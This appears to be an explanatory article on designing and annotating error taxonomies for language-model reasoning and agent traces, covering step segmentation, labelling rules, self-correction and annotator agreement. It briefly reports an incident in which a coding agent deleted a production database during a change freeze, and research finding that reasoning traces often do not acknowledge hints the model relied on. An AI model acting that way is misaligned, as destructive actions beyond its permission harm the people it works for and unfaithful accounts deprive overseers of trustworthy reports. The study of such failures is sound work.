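# Building error taxonomies for reasoning traces that hold up under annotation

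## Reasoning traces, error categories and what a taxonomy must do

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between receiving a task and giving its final answer. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, the trace also includes its actions and their results. An error taxonomy is a set of named and defined categories for the mistakes in such traces, including how the categories relate to each other. Researchers use these taxonomies to count mistakes and compare models, and developers use them to decide what to fix.

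Checking only the final answer is cheaper, and many benchmarks stop there. The trouble, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), is that an accuracy figure gives an engineer very little to debug with. A right answer can also sit on top of bad reasoning. Take a small problem. Pens cost $3 each and every fourth pen is free. Maya takes 10 pens and pays with $50. What is her change? Two pens are free, so Maya pays for eight, which comes to $24, and gets $26 back. Now suppose a model writes this:

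1. 10/4 = 2.5, so 3 pens are free.
2. She pays for 7.
3. 7 × 3 = 24.
4. 50 − 24 = 26.
5. Shops charge no tax on pens, so this stands.

The answer is correct, but the trace contains several errors. Step 1 rounds 2.5 up, although half a group of four earns no free pen. Step 2 subtracts correctly (10 − 3 = 7) but starts from the wrong number of free pens, so it is an inherited error, meaning sound reasoning from an earlier wrong result. Step 3 is an arithmetic error, since 7 × 3 is 21, and it happens to add back the $3 that the bad rounding took off the bill. Step 4 subtracts correctly. Step 5 relies on a claim about tax that nothing in the problem supports.

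Traces like this are common enough to matter. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the earliest wrong step, if any, in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on problems from a grade-school set, and 51.8% did on Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models released in 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

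The pen trace comes with numbered steps. Real traces seldom do, so someone has to divide them into steps. A step is the unit that receives a label, such as a sentence, a paragraph or one action of an agent. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe the usual rules, which split at sentence ends or blank lines, and warn that the size of the steps then depends on how the model writes. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split traces from a small model in its "thinking" mode at blank lines and got hundreds of steps per trace, sometimes over a thousand.

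### Labels, codebooks and taxonomies

An annotator is a person who reads traces and assigns labels to them, and a model that does this is a model annotator. A label may simply be "wrong" or may name a category. Annotators work from a codebook, the written instructions for applying the taxonomy. According to *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to audit codebooks, the entry for a category contains a definition, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and examples. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) adds instructions for ambiguous cases and holds that people or models who have read the codebook should be able to label a text with minimal disagreement.

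Exclusion criteria can settle disagreements between careful annotators. Suppose the entry for "arithmetic error" reads only "the step contains a wrong number". One annotator marks step 2 of the pen trace because Maya should pay for eight pens, while another leaves it unmarked because 10 − 3 is 7. Adding the line "do not mark a correct calculation on a wrong input" resolves the disagreement, and step 3 is then the only arithmetic error in the trace.

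*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with two or more possible values. The values on each dimension must be mutually exclusive, so no object has more than one, and collectively exhaustive, so every object has at least one.

Schemes for reasoning traces often break this rule if one reads them as a single list. Lee and Hockenmaier group the field's evaluation criteria under four headings:

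- groundedness: the step is true to the facts in the question;
- validity: the step contains no error of inference or calculation;
- coherence: earlier steps supply what the step needs;
- utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

They say that one step can fail several of these criteria at once. Step 5 of the pen trace, for example, has no basis in the question and doesn't help reach the answer. Treating each criterion as its own yes/no dimension would make the scheme satisfy the strict definition again, but annotators would have to make four decisions per step instead of one, and their time is expensive.

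### Who uses error categories

Benchmark builders must define what counts as a mistake before they can score a model at finding mistakes. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to look for four types: mathematical errors (a wrong calculation or formula), logical errors (an invalid deduction), conceptual errors (a misunderstood concept) and completeness errors (a missing condition or justification). They asked only for the position of the earliest error, not its type, because they judged classifying errors intractable. Locating the error was still hard, even for annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators gave the same result, and about 30% of solutions were discarded.

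Researchers also use error categories to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution so that a second model can search for solutions whose steps score well. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it contains a consistency error (a conflict with the question or with earlier steps), then scores the step. For comparison, they trained a version that predicts only whether the step contains any error.

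| Measure | Any error | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench (F1) | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| PRMBench, a benchmark of subtler step errors | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics problems solved with the scores guiding the search (average, %) | 45.4 | 48.3 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. Even dividing errors into just two kinds helped, though hardly at all on PRMBench. The human labels in the training data recorded only that a step was wrong, and a language model added the kind of error afterwards. The experiment is therefore evidence that the distinction is useful to a reward model, but it doesn't show whether two people would classify the same errors the same way.

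Developers debugging agents want to know where a run went wrong and who should fix it. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs. Annotators read each run step by step and wrote a short note at every failure. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. They grouped the notes into nine root causes, including invalid tool calls, misread tool output and requests that left out necessary information. The mix of causes differed sharply between systems. Requests that left out necessary information were the root cause of a third of the failed runs in a retail customer-service benchmark, but of none in Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, where misread tool output was the most common cause, at 34%. Annotating each run took 20 minutes or more, and the full set took about 62 hours.

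Distinguishing between error categories is useful because they need different repairs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two errors that look the same to a user because in both the agent's tool call keeps failing. If the agent repeats the call and ignores the error message, the developer should add retry limits and monitoring. If the request was valid but the external service had changed, the developer should track versions of that service.

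### Three tests

Nickerson and colleagues ask that a taxonomy be concise, robust (able to tell its objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They regard these as necessary conditions only. The one sufficient condition they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. For labelled traces it is possible to be more exacting, because three properties are open to measurement:

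- Agreement: annotators working independently give the same labels.
- Coverage: few of the errors in the traces fall outside the categories.
- Harm: the category of an error helps to predict the damage that follows.

The first thing to check in a taxonomy is whether annotators agree when they apply it. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, call reliability a prerequisite for showing that a coding scheme is valid, since inconsistent labels cannot all be correct. The usual statistics subtract the agreement that random labelling would produce. One of them, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 runs and obtained a mean kappa of 0.89. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports much lower agreement for annotators who labelled patterns of reasoning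 (not errors) in 34 traces from each of two models. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other, and a revised scheme raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.19. It would be unwise to base a claim about models on these labels, even after the revision.

But agreement is easy to get if a taxonomy has to meet no other requirement. If the only category were "false equation", anyone with a calculator would mark step 3 of the pen trace and nothing else. Kappa would be close to 1, but the bad rounding and the tax claim would go unrecorded.

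Published taxonomies have gaps of this kind too. Li and colleagues took 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub and compared their own categories with MAST, an earlier taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems. By their mapping, 63% of the episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 episodes individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 by the mapping. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so coverage is itself a matter of judgement. The comparison is also a little unfair to MAST, because its categories concern coordination between agents, where they make finer distinctions than Li and colleagues' do, while a great many of the GitHub episodes involve broken tools and services. Still, a team that used MAST to sort such episodes would find no category for most of them. Writing one's own categories doesn't guarantee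 coverage either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose early taxonomy omitted the failure modes that dominated its own traces.

Full coverage is also easy to achieve. The categories "careless", "confused" and "overconfident" could together cover every error in the pen trace. But two annotators could disagree about whether rounding 2.5 up to 3 is careless or confused, and a codebook could hardly help them decide, because nothing in the trace shows which it is.

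A taxonomy can pass on agreement and coverage and still have no practical use. For example, one could sort errors by the operation in the faulty step: division, multiplication, other arithmetic, or no arithmetic. These categories don't overlap and cover every error, and annotators would rarely disagree. But there is little reason to expect division errors to hurt people more than multiplication errors. Nickerson and colleagues discuss a criterion close to the harm test, that one should be able to infer a thing's unobserved properties from its class, and reject it as a universal requirement. That seems right for a library catalogue, but a developer with forty kinds of error and time to fix five has more need of a taxonomy that meets this criterion.

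Harm here ranges from a wrong final answer to damage suffered by somebody who relied on the model. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents, including one from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. They also insist that errors, harms and risks are different things to classify. This matters for the harm test because a category whose definition already mentions the damage, such as "dangerous advice", predicts damage by definition, so we learn nothing by testing it.

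The pen trace shows that even with clean categories, the damage from an error is hard to predict, because it depends on the surrounding steps and on what people do with the text. The arithmetic error helped, since the model would have given the wrong answer, $29, if it had correctly calculated 7 × 3 = 21. The tax claim didn't affect the answer, but a reader who believed it and shopped somewhere with a sales tax would not bring enough money.

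### What a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace may not record how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its written steps match the mechanism that produced the answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that even models trained to reason at length do not always produce faithful traces. To test faithfulness, researchers often plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that reasoning models acknowledge relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

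Du and colleagues measured the gap step by step. They cut a trace off after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote at two points, in nearly interchangeable words, that it might have made an error and should check. The earlier remark did not change the count, but the later one led to a misplaced sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models judging from the text alone identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline but well below the achievable ceiling. This limits the harm test, because two steps that deserve the same label can affect the answer very differently.

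A category should also describe only what annotators can see in the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer straight from the question and writes invalid steps around it. A model that had already guessed $26 might write "7 × 3 = 24", but so, equally, might a model that made two unrelated slips. Annotators cannot tell which happened from the trace, so the label for step 3 should be "wrong product" rather than "worked backwards from the answer".

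## Dividing the trace and deciding which errors to mark

Before naming any categories, the builder of a taxonomy has to decide how large a step is and which wrong steps annotators should mark. Both decisions change the error counts and agreement figures, even when the category definitions stay the same.

### The size of a step

Step 1 of the pen trace contains a correct division (10/4 = 2.5) and a wrong conclusion from it (3 pens are free). If we split these into separate steps, the trace has six steps, and three of them contain a new mistake: the rounding, the multiplication and the tax claim. If we instead merge step 1 with step 2 and step 3 with step 4, the trace has three steps, and every one contains a mistake. So the share of faulty steps can be 50% or 100% for the same text. Comparing two models by errors per step is therefore unsafe if one writes shorter paragraphs.

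Early dataset builders avoided the problem of dividing traces into steps by controlling how the model wrote. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, generated one step at a time by stopping the model at the end of each line.

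That does not help with traces that already exist. Zheng and colleagues had solutions from twelve open models, some of which split a solution into many fragments while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model also altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, so they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. The reformatted solutions average about five steps on grade-school problems and seven to nine on Olympiad-level ones.

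Long traces from reasoning models need more merging. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used the same method on about 2,000 such traces, asking for steps that each keep related sentences together and form a distinct unit of reasoning. They then trained a model on the result so that it would write in such steps from the start.

The action is a natural unit for dividing an agent's trace. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats each command that a coding agent executes as one step, which allows runs from four agent frameworks to be compared. But a single action can still be too coarse. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied an airline agent with a tool for modifying reservations. When the agent misused the tool, it might have misjudged whether the airline's rules allowed the change, or it might have carried out a permitted change incorrectly. *Aegis*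 split the call into two subtasks, judging and acting, because the two mistakes need different fixes. A need for different fixes seems a good reason to split a step in any kind of trace, but every extra boundary gives annotators another place to disagree about where an error sits.

### Four rules for marking errors

Once the trace is divided into steps, annotators need to know which wrong steps to mark. Most published schemes follow one of four rules, and these rules produce different labels for the pen trace.

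| Rule | Steps marked in the pen trace |
| --- | --- |
| Only the first error | 1 |
| Every new error, but no inherited ones | 1, 3, 5 |
| Every step that is wrong or builds on a wrong step | 1, 2, 3, 5 and probably 4 |
| Only the error that caused the failure | none |

Annotators following the last rule mark nothing because the answer, $26, is right and there is no failure to explain. The error in step 1 would have made the answer wrong if the slip in step 3 had not happened to cancel it.

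Step 4 is hard to label because it subtracts the correct bill, 24, from 50, but the model got 24 through a wrong multiplication. An annotator who follows the chain of reasoning would mark the step as an inherited error. One who compares the trace with a reference solution would find the same subtraction there and leave the step unmarked. A codebook that covers inherited errors needs a rule for this case.

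Even "the first error" can be a different step depending on whether a true but unexplained statement counts as an error. Suppose a solution opens with "She pays for 8 pens" and gives no reason. Zheng and colleagues count a gap like this as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, so their annotators would probably let it pass. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a checker of mathematical reasoning using the proof-checking language Lean, marks the first unjustified step, which would be this one. Its checker often flags a step earlier than the human label in ProcessBench. The paper attributes most of the checker's shortfall on that benchmark to the difference in convention, but does not test this directly. Its own figures leave some room for doubt, because the number of early flags rose from 236 to 379 within 50 training updates while both conventions stayed the same.

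### First errors in short solutions

Marking only the first error became standard through PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by one model, to competition mathematics problems. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. They used negative for incorrect or unreasonable steps and neutral for ambiguous ones, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count those steps as right or wrong.

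"Let's Verify Step by Step" used labels only up to the first incorrect step, for two reasons. The first was to compare fairly with reward models trained on final answers alone, since labels beyond the first mistake would have increased the step-trained model's information advantage. The second was to limit the labeling work, since deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake. These are good reasons when training a reward model, but they have little to do with describing the mistakes a model makes. Anyone who builds categories from such data sees only the first mistake in each incorrect solution.

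PRM800K is also a poor guide to how often errors occur, because the researchers deliberately showed annotators convincing failures, meaning solutions with a wrong final answer that their current reward model rated highly.

Tyen and colleagues applied the first-error rule outside mathematics in BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces on five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. A program labelled most of the bracket traces. For the other four tasks, at least three annotators without special expertise read each trace and stopped at the first wrong step. In one trace, the model leaves out "hypochlorite" while sorting four words, an error that takes no expertise to notice. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998.

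Hardly any other work on reasoning errors reports agreement this high, and the choice of tasks probably explains most of it. The researchers picked tasks on which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, and most of the traces are short. The result shows that people can apply the first-error rule almost perfectly when each step is easy to check, but not how well they would do on harder material.

ProcessBench is the best documented test of that. Zheng and colleagues recruited doctoral-level annotators, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

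Three annotators read each solution first, and a fourth and a fifth joined only if those three disagreed. Answers matched if they named the same step or if they were all "no error". Besides the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached three matching answers, the researchers discarded the rare ones (under 1%) with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error. Among the solutions that stayed, the first three annotators agreed this often:

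| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because annotators have only one way to mark a solution as sound, but can mark an error at any of the nine steps in a nine-step solution. Difficulty must also matter, because agreement falls steadily from easy problems to hard ones in both columns, including between OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, whose solutions are about equally long.

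The final labels are also less certain than agreement among three experts suggests. For 26.6% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, three answers matched only after all five experts had annotated the solution, so two experts had disagreed with the published label.

These percentages can't be compared directly with alpha, because they don't subtract chance agreement and they count a solution as agreed only if all three annotators match. Even so, the difference from BIG-Bench Mistake is large. Trained mathematicians who could see the answer often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong, even though the solutions averaged fewer than ten steps.

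### Traces that correct themselves

Zheng and colleagues stopped annotating at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a model calculates x = 2 when x is 3, then uses 2 in its algebra without making any new mistakes, annotators can reasonably call the algebra right or wrong. Stopping early avoids this disagreement and loses little if the later steps only carry the mistake forward.

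Reasoning models often go back and repair their mistakes. Here is a version of the pen trace in which this happens:

1. 10/4 = 2.5, so 3 pens are free.
2. She pays for 7.
3. Wait, half a group earns nothing. Only 2 are free.
4. She pays for 8, and 8 × 3 = 24.
5. 50 − 24 = 26.

An annotator who marks only the first error stops there, so the label doesn't record whether the model later fixed it, and a trace that recovered gets the same label as one that never did. In a trace of several hundred steps, marking an early slip that the model fixes two lines later would leave everything after it unlabeled, including any mistake that made the final answer wrong.

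*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. The paper's main method relies on this assumption, but according to an appendix, it fails once a later step can correct an earlier one.

Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one free of errors and one containing errors that the model later repaired. They then had existing reward models judge whether each solution was correct. The best reward model's accuracy fell from 98% on the error-free set to 88% on the repaired set. Two others fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

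They propose two labelling rules for the steps after an error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a wrong step is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. *BioPRM* (2026), on checking laboratory protocols in biology, has a different rule for inherited errors: a mistake upstream does not automatically make the later steps erroneous. Song and colleagues, who look for the first subtask that failed, leave out errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. In the self-correcting pen trace these conventions lead to four different sets of labels:

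| Convention | Marked as wrong | Marked as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 | none after step 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| *BioPRM* | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Song and colleagues | none | all |

For training a reward model, it makes sense to call step 2 wrong, because a search should not continue from there. For a taxonomy, it is a bad idea to count step 2 as a separate error. If a model makes one mistake and the next forty steps build on it, the propagation rule marks forty-one steps wrong, and the mistake's category appears to dominate the trace. It is better to give only the original mistake a category and mark the later steps "inherited", naming the step each one depends on. This takes more annotation time, but it records both the original mistake and the steps it affected.

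Another option is to label whole episodes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 error events in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. For each event, they marked the onset, the point of recognition if the agent showed that it had noticed the error, and the recovery if there was one. In one run, the agent selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field on an airline's site, types "SEA" into it at step 4, notices the mistake at step 5 and gets back to the airline's page at step 8. This counts as one error, although it spans several steps. Failed attempts to fix a mistake belong to the same event, but a mistake that returns after a successful repair starts a new one.

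By this method, the agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, so a codebook that leaves out self-corrected errors would have removed about half of the errors in these runs. A developer who only wants to know why runs fail can ignore those errors, but they matter for finding out what the model is bad at, since the next model may make the same mistakes and not correct them.

Annotators also can't find repairs just by looking for words like "wait". In 172 of the 725 recoveries, Duan and colleagues could not identify a point where the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learn nothing new, and then pick the right product.

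The opposite mistake is to treat every change of direction as a correction. The instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, exclude ordinary elimination from corrections. A model that considers a hypothesis and rejects it has made no error. *AbductionBench* also counts contradictions that the trace never resolves separately from explicit corrections. In the self-correcting pen trace, step 3 would count as one correction, and the clash between "3 pens are free" and "only 2 are free" would not count as an unresolved contradiction.

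These schemes record more than the first-error rule does, but they ask annotators for harder judgements. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three computer science undergraduates mark every error in 50 failed agent runs. A mark counted only if the annotator could cite something that the step contradicted, such as an instruction or an earlier observation. Agreement on which steps were wrong was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.54. The annotators then sorted the errors that had not caused the failure into three groups:

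- repaired: a later step put the mistake right (62%);
- persistent: later steps went on relying on it (31%);
- dormant: nobody fixed it, but nothing depended on it (7%).

If an agent counts four search results as two but never uses the number, the error is dormant. Agreement on these groups was only 0.38, so the percentages are rough. To call an error dormant, an annotator has to read the whole rest of the run to check that nothing relies on it. A codebook that records repairs should at least require annotators to name the repairing step, as Qi and colleagues did, so that someone else can check the claim.

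### The decisive step in agent traces

When an agent's run fails, annotators look for the step that caused the failure, usually because somebody wants to fix the agent. That step is often not the first error. If the last line of the self-correcting pen trace read "50 − 24 = 36", the first error would still be the rounding in step 1, but the model corrected that, so the wrong answer would come from step 5. The 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues studied averaged 7.6 errors each, only one of which was the critical error.

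Researchers don't agree on what makes a step decisive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact. Two steps later, a second agent, the verifier, lets it through, and the task fails. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the mistake.

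Li, Yao and colleagues would label the invented fact, because their annotators work backwards from the failing test. They first find the step that directly produced the error, then ask which earlier decision led to that step. They repeat the question until the steps before contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions, and then label the earliest bad decision in the chain.

Qi and colleagues would probably choose the invented fact too. They look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming everything afterwards went well.

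Both labels are useful to a developer, who could make the first agent more careful or the verifier stricter. But the definition by Chen and colleagues requires more judgment from the annotator. Taken literally, few failures are inevitable before the agent's last action, since an agent could always reread its work and notice the problem. Annotators therefore have to judge which component was responsible for catching the mistake, which requires knowing how the system divides up the work. Backward tracing requires less of this knowledge, but it can lead to much earlier steps, and annotators may disagree about when to stop.

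*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed failed attempts by AI tools to fix software bugs. The agreement figures for this study and the ones above look fairly similar at first sight.

| Study | Agreement on the decisive step | How the researchers obtained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Cohen's kappa 0.73 | two annotators on a random 15% of runs |
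| Chen and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 | first round, before any discussion |
| Liu and colleagues | Cohen's kappa 0.72 to 0.77 (range also covers type of failure) | two annotators per case, before adjudication |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | annotators saw suggestions from three models |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 | the same, after removing 24 of 110 runs |

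Ranking the definitions by these numbers would be a mistake. CodeTracer's annotators were its authors, who had also written the guidelines. Each labelled all the runs on a given task, with the reference solution and the working environment at hand. That is a sensible way to get accurate labels, but a kappa of 0.73 between authors doesn't show that outsiders could reach the same figure from the written guidelines. Some of the agreement also comes from conventions for hard cases, such as counting a partly right step as incorrect by default.

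The alpha of 0.64 from Chen and colleagues is lower, but it better reflects independent agreement because it is based on the labels annotators chose before they talked to each other. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels are necessarily unanimous. Chen and colleagues say they divided the traces evenly among the three annotators, so it is unclear how many traces had more than one independent label.

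Annotators agreed more often on the responsible agent (0.72) than on the step, as expected, since two annotators who choose different steps by the same agent still agree on the agent. If a developer only needs to know which agent to repair, asking annotators for the agent alone gives a more reliable label.

The kappa of 0.91 in TRAJDEBUG needs the most caution. Before choosing a step, the annotators saw which step each of three language models had chosen, along with details of why the run had failed. The failure details are legitimate help, but annotators who see the same suggestions may agree because they follow them. Qi and colleagues found that each model's suggestion matched the final label in between 53% and 77% of the customer service runs, and they conclude that no single model determined the labels. That is fair, but the annotators could still have relied on the suggestions when they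 were unsure, and only a group working without them could show how much this raised agreement. Run length may also explain part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.67, since the customer service runs average 29 steps and the coding runs 120.

Annotation also depends on what annotators can see, and no codebook can make up for information missing from the trace. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They judged that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably tell from these logs what had caused the failure.

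### Is the disagreement real?

All of these researchers assume that each failure has one decisive step and that disagreement is a problem to solve. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject this view in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that a failed run often has several defensible explanations, because experts have different ideas of what the agents should have done. One analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and marks the step where they wrote code instead. Another considers code a reasonable start and marks a later step.

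For the MP-Bench dataset, three experienced engineers labeled every step of 289 failed runs, spending about 115 hours each. They worked independently and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The dataset keeps all of these labels and ranks the steps in each run by how many engineers marked them, so that a developer can start with the ones that all three saw as a problem.

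The 16.2% sounds worse than it is. The same figures imply that when one engineer marked a step, a second had also marked it about 48% of the time. That is still low, but the study doesn't show that the disagreement is unavoidable. The researchers gave the engineers no shared standard for a correct run because they didn't want to steer them. People without a common rule for choosing between a web search and code will disagree about that choice. Adding such a rule to a codebook would probably remove some of the disagreement.

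However, some of the disagreement would disappear only because the rule is arbitrary, and here the argument is strong. "Mark the earliest decision in the chain" makes annotators agree, but the earliest decision isn't necessarily the true cause. A practical response is to write rules for disagreements that come from unclear instructions, and to keep several labels where annotators who understand the rules still give different, well-argued answers. Telling these cases apart requires the annotators' reasons as well as their labels. MP-Bench records a reason and a better action for every marked step, which is worth copying.

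### Discarding contested cases

Many researchers remove the cases that annotators could not agree on, which raises the reported agreement even if nobody's labelling has improved. The size of this increase can be estimated for the coding runs in TRAJDEBUG.

Three annotators labelled 110 runs. Before calculating agreement, Qi and colleagues removed the 24 runs in which no two annotators chose the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the removed runs, where no pairs agreed, lowers this to 66.7% × 86/110, or about 52%. Kappa should fall by a similar amount, from 0.67 to a little over 0.5, because two annotators choosing from about 120 steps would rarely pick the same one by chance.

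The same applies to ProcessBench. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Hardly any of the discarded solutions can have had three matching answers, so if 30% of all solutions were discarded, these annotators agreed on only about 46% of everything they read.

Zheng and colleagues had a good reason to discard contested solutions. A benchmark needs labels that are clearly right, and scoring models on contested solutions would penalise defensible answers. But agreement on the remaining solutions is weak evidence that a labelling scheme works, because new traces arrive unfiltered and annotators will need the codebook most for the contested ones. The discarded solutions are also unlikely to be a random sample. Annotators of ProcessBench needed more rounds to agree on harder problems, which suggests that discarding removed more solutions to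 these problems, along with the kinds of error typical of them.

In the study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues discarded disagreements less visibly, by counting a step as an error only if all three annotators had marked it. This kept out doubtful errors, but it also makes 7.6 errors per run a low estimate.

Liu and colleagues show that discarding disputed cases isn't necessary. Two annotators independently labelled all 150 cases, and the researchers calculated kappa from these labels before the annotators discussed their disagreements. Fewer than 8% of cases remained unsettled and went to a group discussion, where a senior researcher chose the final label. This is slow (the main round of annotation took about 620 hours), and an ambiguous case is still ambiguous after a senior researcher labels it. But the kappa covers the whole sample, and the disputed cases remain available for improving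 the codebook.

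## Starting from the categories of mathematics annotation

Much of the work on labelling reasoning steps began in mathematics, but the best documented dataset there, ProcessBench, has no category labels to reuse. Zheng and colleagues listed four kinds of error for their annotators without asking them to categorize the errors they found, citing "the intractability of intentional categorization".

The categories overlap, which may be what worried them. Wrong use of a formula is listed as a mathematical error, and misapplying a mathematical concept as a conceptual error. A model that finds the area of a circle with the formula for the circumference has arguably made both. Zheng and colleagues also presented the list as incomplete and encouraged annotators to use their own expertise. This works for finding errors, since an annotator can see that a step is wrong without naming the kind of mistake,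 but it is no basis for counting errors by kind.

Other researchers did ask annotators to label the kind of error, and some obtained good agreement. That agreement seems to have depended a lot on which categories the researchers had merged beforehand.

### Five recurring categories

Schemes for mathematics mostly draw on the same five categories: calculation errors, faulty logic, misunderstood concepts, misread problems and omissions. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) had science and engineering graduates label 2,000 answers from language models, 610 of which were wrong. *ERRORRADAR* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 2,500 illustrated problems from a school question bank, each paired with pupils' most common wrong answer.

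| Idea | Zheng and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | wrong calculation, algebra or use of a formula | wrong arithmetic, algebra or approximation within a sound approach | wrong arithmetic, unit conversion or sign |
| Logic | invalid deduction or unwarranted assumption | wrong method or strategy, or a missed case | wrong use of logical relationships |
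| Concept | misunderstood or misapplied concept | no separate category | missing or wrong knowledge |
| Comprehension | part of "conceptual" | no separate category | misread question |
| Completeness | missing condition or justification that affects validity | missing steps or unfinished answer ("expression error") | no separate category |

Yan and colleagues also have a category for misreading the picture.

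The same mistake can change category from one column to the next. Using the wrong formula is a mathematical error in the first, a logic error in the second (as an incorrect method) and probably a knowledge error in the third. Comparing studies by category name is therefore unsafe. Logic errors make up 52% of the wrong answers in MathDebugger, while reasoning errors make up 38% in ErrorRadar. Adding the knowledge errors and misread questions, which MathDebugger doesn't separate from logic, raises the ErrorRadar figure to 48%, so most of the apparent difference between models and pupils comes from the definitions.

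### One label for a whole solution

Liang and colleagues gave each wrong answer a single label. Annotators solved the problem themselves and then labelled the earliest error that made the solution invalid. They labelled it "logic" if the model had set up the equation wrongly, and "computing" if the equation was right but the arithmetic after it was wrong. In the paper's example, a model sets up an equation that contradicts a condition in the problem and later works out 5 + 5 + 2 as 10. The answer's only label is "logic", so the annotation doesn't record the addition error.

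Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and experts then settled the disagreements. The figures below are Fleiss' kappa, apparently calculated before the experts' decisions.

| Label | Easier problems | Harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Logic error | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Computing error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Expression error | 0.87 (only 15 answers) | 0.81 |

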